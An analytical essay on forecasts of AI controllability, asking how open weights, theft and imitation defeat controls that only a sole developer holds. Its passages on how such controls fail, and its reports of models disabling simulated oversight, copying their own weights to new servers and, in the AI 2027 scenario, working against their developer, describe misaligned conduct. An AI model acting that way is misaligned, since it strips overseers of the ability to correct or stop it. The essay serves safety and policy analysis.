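# Forecasts of AI controllability that assume one developer holds every copy of a model

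## What a controllability forecast predicts, and what holding every copy allows

A controllability forecast predicts whether, or for how long, people will be able to oversee, correct and stop AI systems. Many such forecasts depend on whether the developer, the organisation that trains a model, would notice the model misbehaving, could correct the fault, and could switch the model off if correction failed. They assume that one accountable organisation holds every copy. Publication, theft and imitation by rivals can each make this assumption false. The forecast may then be wrong about whether people can control the technology, even if it was right about what the developer could do.

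### Weights, and who has them

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its hosting partners, and everyone else uses the model over a network.

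*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models published with their training data and code. The important step for control is from letting customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers to letting them download it. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less data and computing power than the original training.) Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor interviewed for CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while other companies control how people deal with it.

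Four roles are easy to confuse. The developer trains the model. A holder is any person or organisation with a copy of the weights. A host rents out the computers a copy runs on, and may not know what its customer is running. A user sends requests to the model and may never have a copy of the weights. With an open-weight model, these can be four unconnected parties in different countries. A sole holder is one organisation that has, or governs, every copy.

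If Anthropic's account in a 2026 court case is right, a developer can keep its weights unpublished and still not control every copy. The Pentagon had labelled the company, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic might cut off access at any time because of its views on AI safety, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Government lawyers also raised the prospect of harmful updates, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic told the appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the military has deployed it in classified networks (Newsday, 2026). In the same filing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it said it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" there. Both statements served the party making them,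 so they are weak evidence of how the system is built.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot stop or correct it. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the system may be doing exactly what that person wants. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control under malfunctions and misuse under malicious use, but they allow that the two can overlap, because somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control.

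Definitions of loss of control differ on whose control counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews existing definitions and finds no consensus that policymakers could use. Bengio and colleagues define it as systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

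Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model and retrains it to ignore its original limits, and the model then does what the hobbyist asks. Under the definition that mentions developers, control has been lost, because the developer cannot steer that copy. Control remains under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, because the hobbyist has it. The European wording is unclear here, because the hobbyist can shut down one copy but nobody can shut down all of them, and "the model" could mean either.

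Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe scenarios: the AI system has capabilities that could undermine control, it has a propensity to use them to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. A sole holder has some influence over all three. When someone else gets a copy, they get its capabilities, can retrain its propensities, and decide what it may connect to and what it may do without asking.

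### The levers of a sole holder

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the powers a developer has after deployment if it hosts its own model: monitoring, rate limits, revocation, safeguard updates and withdrawal. They add that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses attacks that extract personal data from models, gives retraining as another response open to a service provider.

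| Lever | What it depends on | Why it fails on someone else's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Requests and answers pass through servers that the developer can log | The traffic never reaches the developer |
| Limit rates | The server counts each account's requests and refuses the excess | Only the holder's own hardware sets a limit |
| Revoke access | The server checks an account or key before it answers | The file runs without asking anyone |
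| Patch safeguards | Filters and standing instructions surround the model on the server | The holder can leave the filters out and ignore the update |
| Retrain | The developer swaps the file that answers requests | The old file goes on working |
| Withdraw the model | The developer stops serving the file | Other copies remain |

Monitoring, rate limits and revocation work only on traffic between users and the developer's servers. Patching, retraining and withdrawal change only what those servers run. None of the six affects a copy running on someone else's machine, so the holder needs no special skill to evade them.

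CBS News describes a case in which Anthropic used several of these controls in sequence. In 2026, the company found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could find this partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The lack of such controls can also attract users. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, from the Jamestown Foundation, explains that open weights appeal to Chinese government, financial and military users because these users can run a model offline on classified data and no foreign provider can cut them off.

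Patching is the quickest way to control a model after release. Hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone at once, as Bengio and colleagues note, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anybody install one. Anyone holding a copy of an open-weight model can also easily switch off filters that sit outside it, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Hosts can also change a model without telling its users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic retreated from hidden limits on a hosted model after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Outsiders have few ways to check for such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) had to rely on public model listings, documentation and the models' answers to ordinary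 requests, because nobody outside a provider can see its internal systems.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* treats a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment, whereas patching a filter may not require one. Withdrawing a model ends the service for everyone, including those who depend on it, and the developer may prefer to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

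Some researchers are trying to build a lock that stays with a model file when it is copied, which would let a developer revoke access to copies on other people's machines. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to keep a leaked model practically unusable without a secret key, even after an adversary has fine-tuned it. According to the paper, small changes to the weights could disable earlier locks and give unauthorised users the model's full predictive power. The new scheme assumes that the components that store and release the keys are trustworthy and that the adversary has limited data. It would be of little use for an open release, which is meant to let everyone run the model.

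Every copy of a model carries whatever training has put into the weights, including a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. Its value then depends on tamper resistance, which is how well a limit built into a model survives deliberate changes to the weights, and most current limits survive them badly.

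Holding every copy of a model does not guarantee control over it. Tse and colleagues concede that providers of closed models see little of what happens downstream, and that customers can override safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the safeguards on closed Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked part of it. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

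### Four routes out of one developer's hands

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability to more actors. Four routes lead there, and they leave the developer with different powers.

A developer that openly releases a model file keeps all six levers over any service it runs but loses them over every downloaded copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, made this distinction in a risk policy of December 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the company will assess the publication of weights separately from access through its website and programming interface, because it can control requests and update protections on its own service. Platforms can take down a published file, which hinders casual users, but neither they nor the developer can recall the copies already made.

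Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Publishing such a model therefore does not immediately put it within everyone's reach. They sort potential holders into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a model developer's. But these groups can use one another's work. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run unchanged.

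A thief can take the same file without the developer's consent, and perhaps without its knowledge. As after an open release, the developer can still manage its own service but can do nothing to the stolen copy. There may be only one new holder, with reasons to keep the file secret. Bengio and colleagues see an added danger because closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. A model might also copy its own weights. Bengio and colleagues describe at least one laboratory study in which a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own weights to new servers, but they judged in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete the key steps of replicating themselves outside a laboratory.

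Deliberate sharing with a known partner is milder than either, because the developer knows who has the file and can write a contract, but the technical position is the same. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, whether the provider published them or gave them to one partner.

When a third party alters a copy of a model, the developer's remaining control depends on where the change happens. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service produces a variant on the developer's servers, where, as Toh and Jain note, the provider can detect abuse and revoke access. The developer has no such control over someone who alters a downloaded or stolen copy. That person can retrain it, merge it with other models, compress it for cheaper hardware, or connect it to tools that let it act by itself, and then pass it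 on. Toh and Jain point out that the developer evaluated one model but people run its many descendants, and no mechanism ensures that anybody evaluates those before use. Casper and colleagues add that successive modifiers are often in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm.

Another developer can reproduce a model's ability without a copy of its weights, either independently or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The original developer keeps all six levers over its own model but has none over the rival's. Monitoring and rate limits may delay distillation, since the imitator needs a large supply of outputs, but they do nothing against independent work. The rival may be the sole holder of its model, with the full set of levers, or it may publish the weights. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers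 that have released formidable systems for coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks with open weights.

### Two questions

Whether one developer can control its own model is a narrower question than whether everyone with a given ability can be constrained, whichever model supplies that ability.

Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, runs only on its developer's servers. Staff log its use, and in a drill they take it offline within ten minutes, so the developer can control Heron. An employee then sells the weights to a firm abroad, which removes Heron's limits and rents the result to anyone who pays. When the developer repeats the drill, every copy on its servers again stops within ten minutes, but the firm's customers can keep using Heron without interruption. A forecaster who tested only the developer's control over its own copies would report no change, even though the firm and its customers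 are not under the developer's constraints.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose Heron needs so much hardware that only five hosts in the world can run it, and enforced laws oblige all five to check what their customers run. The developer has no power over the stolen copy, but the hosts can stop it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) claims something similar about the real world, that developers lose control once they publish weights but governments can still achieve something with export controls applied at the right chokepoints.

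Even without a theft, control by Heron's developer would constrain the ability for only a limited time. How long depends partly on the lag between a capability's appearance in the best closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A failure to constrain everyone would not necessarily lead to harm. That depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights strengthen defenders. CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

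It is debatable how much the wider question bears on loss of control, as distinct from misuse. Tse and colleagues accept that many existing risk protocols fail when a model is openly released, because the protocols assume a developer who can gate access, monitor use and roll the model back. Yet they leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence of such an effect, and they commit to adding it if evidence appears. They developed their framework jointly with Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models. They also say that developers cannot observe what happens to downloaded copies, which is where much of the missing evidence would have to come from.

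## What published forecasts say about who holds the model

AI forecasters rarely state who they expect to have copies of the most capable models. Readers usually have to infer this from the events of a scenario or the remedies the forecaster proposes. A forecaster whose remedies all run on the developer's servers, for example, has assumed that the dangerous copies will run there too.

### A theft and one open-weight model in *AI 2027*

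*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains increasingly capable models, from Agent-0 to Agent-5. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of the story is guesswork but offer it as a plausible course of events.

OpenBrain soon loses sole possession of Agent-2. In January 2027 it is still training the model and decides not to release it. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and so do Chinese spies inside the company. A month later, China steals the weights. OpenBrain had built its security to stop insiders and the best criminal groups, and had barely begun to defend itself against states. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, but the theft succeeds. The President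 retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese developer, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the value of a stolen copy mainly by how much it speeds up the thief's own research. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. By August 2027, after deploying Agent-2 and training it further, it is two months behind, although a month of research by then produces far more progress. It is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about 10% of the world's computing power to OpenBrain's 20%. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author describes China's position after the theft as "near-parity".

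The rival's progress also shapes the story's outcome by affecting what OpenBrain is willing to do with its own model. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and they ask for a halt until they understand why. OpenBrain could still stop using the model, but in October a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, after hearing the argument that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead over DeepCent.

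Officials have by then agreed on an emergency system to shut down datacenters where anyone detects suspicious activity, but it could not shut down DeepCent's copy of Agent-2. The White House's only step against Chinese datacenters has been to ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks.

In early 2026 in the story, several publicly released models, one of them open-weight, match or exceed Agent-0, which had been OpenBrain's latest public model a few months earlier. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The company reassures the government that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. If open-weight developers could match Agent-0 within months, a reader would expect them to match Agent-1 in 2026 or 2027, perhaps without the refusals. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not discuss this, and open-weight models do not appear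 again before the October vote.

The story depends most clearly on a sole holder in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. After an outside evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, it seems alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Kokotajlo and colleagues are reassured because the model is very resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits), so terrorists can get little out of it "while the AI is running on OpenBrain's servers".

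Civilisation may depend on one company, OpenBrain, keeping one file secret, five months after a thief took another file from it. OpenBrain has since closed many of its fast outside connections, so a similar attempt to copy Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. A cheaper model would probably be a smaller file and take less time to steal.

### Amodei's country in a datacenter

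Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the risks of AI in January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies are also the best guide to who Amodei thinks will hold the models.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has perhaps 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. The inhabitants live in one place, and people and organisations elsewhere "rent" them for particular tasks.

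He proposes four defences against the risk that these systems act on aims of their own:

- Developers should get better at training a model's character and values.
- Researchers should learn to diagnose a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
- Companies should monitor their models in live use and publish the problems they find.
- Legislators should require frontier AI companies to be transparent about these practices.

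Developers would have to do most of this work, and the transparency laws Amodei supports also place duties on them. He is "most worried" about the laws and about the least responsible companies, which he thinks could endanger everyone even if the best companies behaved well.

Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and also uses a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. The classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei fears that competitors will remove theirs to save money. He does not discuss people who have the weights and can run the model without a classifier.

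Amodei does not assume a single developer. He expects that if one company refused to build powerful AI, others would do so "nearly as fast". He also ranks the actors who might use it to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He suggests that a non-democratic government might seize a datacenter that a foreign company had built and use the models inside, which is close to a transfer of copies. This worries him less than China does, because a country that can run a frontier model cannot necessarily develop a better one.

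All of these holders are states or large companies. Individuals who want to cause mass death appear in the essay as customers, whom a company can refuse. This explains why Amodei puts so much faith in export controls on chips. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and hopes that withholding them from China will give democracies a few years to develop the technology more carefully. Export controls can slow a state that wants to train a frontier model or run millions of copies, but they do much less to stop someone who wants to run one copy of an existing model.

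Amodei argues that the hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check may fail, because developers use similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways, and because all systems might derive from a few base models. He does not extend this argument to open-weight models, but it would also apply if thousands of independent operators ran variants of one release, since all the variants might share the same flaw.

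### Authors who expect several holders

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that nobody can reliably prevent major states from building or stealing frontier models. Inference compute, the hardware needed to run a trained model, then limits each state, because a state with more of it can run more copies at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they want to keep frontier models and large amounts of compute away from terrorists and other weaker actors.

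The need for compute limits some dangers more than others. Running a million automated researchers takes an enormous datacenter, which a rival can see and threaten. Getting instructions for a weapon and some help with failed laboratory steps takes very little compute. The limit that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on is therefore weakest against misuse by someone who already has a copy of the model and needs only a few long conversations with it.

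Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in a way that does not depend on a developer, and they also allow for holders who download or steal weights. Their *International AI Safety Report* mainly assesses evidence and sets no date for loss of control.

Developers who write a safety framework are in effect forecasting that certain measures will keep a model safe enough up to a certain level of capability. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Amodei, the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These included measures to make the weights harder to steal, so the company did not assume that it would remain the only holder.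 But the classifier that Amodei describes protects only the copies that Anthropic serves.

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote with Z.AI instead starts from the assumption that many parties could hold the model. Each framework fits a different way of releasing a model. Neither developer can use its own framework to predict whether society could control a capability that both offer.

| Text | Assumed holders | What happens when someone else gets a copy | Date or probability |
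|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | One leading company, then China after a theft; an open-weight model matches an early system | China catches up to within two or three months, and the company is less willing to pause | Theft in February 2027; superintelligence by early 2028 |
| Amodei | Companies and states with large datacenters; individuals rent access | A state could use the models in a datacenter it seized; he does not consider published weights | Powerful AI possibly one or two years after January 2026; no figure for the risk |
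| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Major states, through development or theft | Compute limits how many copies the new holder can run, and rivals threaten sabotage | No date |
| Bengio and colleagues | Developers, hosts, and anyone who downloads or steals weights | The developer cannot recall or update the copy | No date for loss of control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Amodei describes it | Anthropic | The company's classifier does not cover the copy | Stricter protections once tests come close to a danger threshold |
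| Tse and colleagues | Anyone from ordinary users to actors with a developer's resources | Safety training is the only mitigation that remains | No date; they do not list loss of control among the risks that release increases |

### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson has argued in three posts that forecasters and safety researchers neglect open models. The first two appeared in 2025, and the third, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, in February 2026. He calls open models an important public good, sees them as one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies, and does not support regulating them today.

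The first post is about a view Dickson calls "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". In August 2024 he asked several leading researchers how they thought about loss of control in open models. Most worried much less about it than about loss of control inside AI companies, usually because they expected the companies' best models to stay well ahead of open ones. They reasoned that the companies would encounter dangerous behaviour first and report it, leaving time to stop anyone from publishing a model that behaved the same way. Dickson believes most researchers and policymakers hold some version of this view, but his evidence is private conversations and his general impression.

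He objects to each step in this reasoning. A company that found a serious problem might not tell anyone. In early 2025 he thought Anthropic had made the strongest disclosure commitments, and even these covered deployed models but not those still in development. If a company did report a problem, other people might not consider it serious. Researchers had no agreed threshold for a serious control risk and disagreed about what recent experiments on deceptive models had shown.

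Even a convincing warning might not stop other developers from publishing their weights. At the time, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba all favoured open releases, and Dickson pointed out that a single company could undo everyone else's restraint. Governments would then have to intervene, but none had committed to doing so, and the relatively modest rules on open models in California's SB 1047 had met fierce opposition. He said any rules would need to apply worldwide and take effect within about a year, before open models caught up. Governments might also need severe penalties and extensive surveillance to enforce them.

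The researchers' argument requires every step to succeed, so only one of Dickson's objections needs to be right. His point about a single company is the most persuasive, because it does not depend on anyone being dishonest or on how a particular legislature behaves. But he goes too far in claiming that one powerful open model would create roughly the same loss-of-control risk as opening every comparable model. One file may be enough for someone who wants to misuse it, but the risk of losing control also depends on how many people run the model, what they connect it to, and how its training makes it behave, so one carefully trained open model is probably safer than that model plus ten carelessly trained ones.

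In the second post he discussed three scenarios he admired: *AI 2027*, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He complained that almost everything important in them happens inside one or two leading companies and governments, or in struggles between them. He thought this was unrealistic because capable open models were already available to armies, criminals and reckless hobbyists.

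*AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the leading company slows down to make its systems safer. Dickson agrees that this could reduce the risk of losing control inside the company, but he argues that it would also delay AI systems strong enough to defend everyone else, while people outside could go on using and improving open models. Risks that need less advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, might therefore grow during a slowdown. The same objection applies to the few extra years that Amodei hopes to gain through export controls, because people with published weights do not have to wait while a careful company works on safety.

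In the third post, Dickson applies the critique to Amodei's essay. He concludes that the essay's defences would mostly fail, because a developer cannot filter, monitor or refuse the users of a downloaded copy. He also doubts that export controls would prevent AI-powered repression, because authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for it.

Dickson had already raised his complaint about *AI 2027* with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo replied that an open-weight equivalent of the story's February 2027 model might appear in 2028, when much stronger closed systems would be able to contain the danger. Dickson objects that this would require surveillance of open-model users almost everywhere within about two years, and that *AI 2027* does not show anyone building it. Amodei warns that some large-scale AI surveillance might amount to a crime against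 humanity. If Dickson is right that surveillance is the only available defence against dangerous open models, Amodei has ruled out much of that defence without proposing a replacement.

### How far the charge of omission holds

*AI 2027* includes an open-weight model that matches Agent-0 in early 2026. Dickson wrote in 2025 that *AI 2027* does not mention open models at all, and repeated in 2026 that both it and Amodei's essay "completely omit any discussion of open models". He was wrong about *AI 2027*. He had counted uses of the phrase "open source" and found one, in a passing remark about activists, but *AI 2027* calls this model "open-weights".

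The mistake does not weaken his criticism much. The open-weight model's only effect is to give OpenBrain a commercial reason to release Agent-1. No criminal or foreign army uses it, and no government asks what will happen when the next open-weight model appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider what terrorists might do with a model's weights, but only for a closed model that terrorists never obtain.

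Dickson is right about the main text of Amodei's essay, which covers terrorists, dictators, rival companies and seized datacenters but doesn't mention published weights. The omission matters more because Amodei says he aims to "map out the risks" humanity faces and start on a battle plan against them.

Dickson exaggerates, however, when he says that all of Amodei's defences assume that bad actors will not have the weights. Amodei also supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, better air disinfection, and faster vaccine development. These would work equally well whether an attacker had used an open model, a closed model or no model. But they do not rescue his plan, because he expects little of them himself. He reasons that biological agents spread quickly and societies respond slowly, so "preventative safeguards will be our main line of defense",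 and many of those safeguards run on a developer's servers.

### Denial, dismissal and limited scope

No forecaster discussed here believes that the developer will be the only holder, though that belief could explain why a forecast leaves other holders out. Even in *AI 2027*, where one company leads throughout, a foreign state has a copy of an important model for most of 2027.

Other forecasters expect more holders but think they will not matter. Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected open models to fall further behind. Readers can check his prediction against the measured lag, and Dickson argued as early as 2025 that the gap was closing. Kokotajlo also thinks open models will matter little, but he gave his reason in a reply to Dickson after publishing *AI 2027*. Someone who reads only the scenario cannot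 tell that its outcome depends on closed systems containing whatever people do with open ones.

This kind of dismissal is justified only if the leading developer is far enough ahead and uses its lead to protect people from everyone else's models. A large lead is not enough if the developer keeps its best system for internal research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

A forecast may also be limited by its purpose. Most research on safeguards against loss of control examines what a developer could do if it wanted to keep control. In a reply to Dickson, the researcher Buck Shlegeris said that his own work assumes such a developer by definition. The existence of another holder does not refute this work unless someone reads it as a forecast for everyone who has a similar model.

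It is harder to explain why Amodei's essay leaves out other holders. His subject is risks to humanity, which includes risks from other holders, and he does not argue that open models will be too weak to matter. He may leave them out because he believes chips are the main bottleneck, which would lead him to expect that only states and large companies could run powerful AI at a dangerous scale. But he also fears that one person with patient, expert guidance could release a biological weapon, and a single copy of a sufficiently capable model could provide that guidance.

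## How the prediction changes when many people hold copies

If one copy of a model can do great harm, a forecast of controllability has to cover every holder. A small chance of failure for each holder can add up to a large chance that somebody fails. Forecasters who expect many holders but do not think they will matter must therefore explain why the failures would stay small. Some cite the leading developers' head start, and others cite the computing power careful holders will have. Supporters of open weights expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers.

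### The chance that somebody fails

Suppose n holders each run a copy of a model for a year, and each has the same probability, p, of losing control of it. One holder keeps control with probability 1 − p. If the holders' failures are independent of one another, all of them keep control with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one loses control is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, the results are:

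| Holders | Chance that at least one loses control | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

Showing that one developer is 99% safe tells us very little about whether a thousand equally careful holders would all be safe. To keep the chance of any failure among the thousand to 1%, each holder's chance of failure would have to be about one in 100,000. The risk also grows over time, because nobody can recall the copies. For 100 holders, each with a 1% chance of failure per year, it reaches about 95% after three years.

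Copies of one model share its flaws, so their failures are not independent. This is a version of Amodei's worry about many systems derived from a few base models. If 1,000 holders are split evenly among ten variants, each copy has a 1% chance of failing, and all copies of a variant fail together, the chance of any failure is 9.6%, compared with over 99.9% if copies failed independently. But each failure now involves at least 100 copies at once, so the average number of failed copies is still ten.

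The probability p that a model fails in any one holder's hands is also unknown. Suppose a forecaster thinks the model is equally likely to be perfectly safe (p = 0) or to have a 2% chance of failing with each holder, so that p averages 1%. If failures are independent given p, the chance of at least one failure among 100 holders is 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be 1%. However many people hold copies, the chance can't exceed 50%, because the forecaster gives the model a 50% chance of being perfectly safe.

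Holders also differ in how careful they are, and a single reckless one can cause a failure. In his first post on open models, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Dickson recalls ChaosGPT, a project from April 2023. An anonymous developer took AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model act on its own, and told it to "destroy humanity". For a holder who gives up control on purpose, p is 100%, so the chance that somebody fails is 100%, however careful the others are. Dickson expects people to try every possible use of AI agents at least once.

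The formula's largest omission is the severity of failures, most of which need not be catastrophes. ChaosGPT, for example, did no serious damage. If q is the probability that a failure becomes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. For a thousand small holders with p at 1% and q at 0.1%, that chance is about 1%. It rises to 9.5% if q is 1%. A single leading developer with the same p, but with systems so powerful that half of all failures would be catastrophic, has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

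These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about q. People who dismiss the danger from open models claim that q is tiny for everyone except the leading developers. They rarely claim that every holder will be careful.

### The head start

Most of the researchers Dickson questioned in 2024 counted on a head start that would leave time to stop the publication of dangerous models. Kokotajlo's forecast does not depend on stopping publication, because he expects the published model to be hopelessly outclassed. When Dickson cited an estimate that open models were about a year behind, Kokotajlo replied that a year is a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, "it is so long that it means irrelevance".

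The same lag between the leading model and the open one could matter more when capability grows faster. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leading model is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the open one. With a four-month lag, it is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months and 16 times as capable if capability doubles every month.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
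|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The formula requires a measure of capability that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, but being 16 times better on that measure does not make a model 16 times better at stopping an attack. The formula also treats the lag as fixed. A theft of the leading model would cut both the lag and the gap to almost nothing. But if the leading developer uses its own models to speed up research and open developers cannot, the lag should grow.

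Dickson asked for surveys or papers to support the claim that other people's models would be irrelevant. Kokotajlo referred him to the research published with *AI 2027* and said he would not trust a survey, since hardly anyone had thought seriously about how fast the takeoff would be. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on his forecast of an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects steady progress, with a doubling every four months and a lag of four months, has no reason to think that a twofold lead makes other people's models irrelevant.

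Kokotajlo expected closed systems to contain a dangerous open model in 2028 because he thought they would be superintelligent by then and used throughout the economy and the armed forces. With unprecedented powers of surveillance, he thought, they would probably find any terrorists who were building a biological weapon. If a group made mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, living things might have no defence against it. He thought the systems would know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe while it wrecked the natural world. He said twice that he was not confident in this.

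He expected no engineered pandemic in 2025–2027, because open models would not be good enough to do the work alone and few groups wanted to do it. His argument for those years is about how many people would try. He would become much more concerned if somebody convinced him that, say, ten groups would love to build a pandemic virus and lacked only the know-how.

Dickson replied that a danger does not shrink just because better models now exist. He asked how a rogue AI system with the best capabilities of 2027 could be terrifying in 2027 and "not even worthy of mention in 2028". He pointed to a scene in *AI 2027*, set in February 2028, in which a model under test offers a plan for a mirror organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone in the world could have a model with the same ability by February 2029.

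How much a lead in AI protects people depends on the danger. When AI systems fight other AI systems, as in a struggle over computer networks, the stronger side tends to win, so a defender with a 64-fold lead should usually prevail. Against a virus, the lead helps only if someone has used it to develop vaccines, install air filters or arrest the plotters before the attack, because having a better model does not in itself prevent infection.

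Faster progress widens the capability gap between the leading model and published models, but it doesn't give anyone more time to prepare. A four-month lag gives four months' warning whether the gap is twofold or 16-fold. If capability doubles every month, the published models also become 16 times more capable during those four months, and legislatures and vaccine factories have to keep up. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that superintelligent systems would speed up the factories too. His forecast then requires the leading developer, or its government, to use those systems to protect people in every country where someone might run an open model.

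Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, makes a more modest version of the argument. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts closed models about six months ahead of open ones and expects them to stay there. If the closed systems are aligned, meaning they reliably act as their developers intend, and the open ones are dangerous, he thinks the closed systems will have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. After that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. He writes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so open models are not spoiling a solution that the big companies already have.

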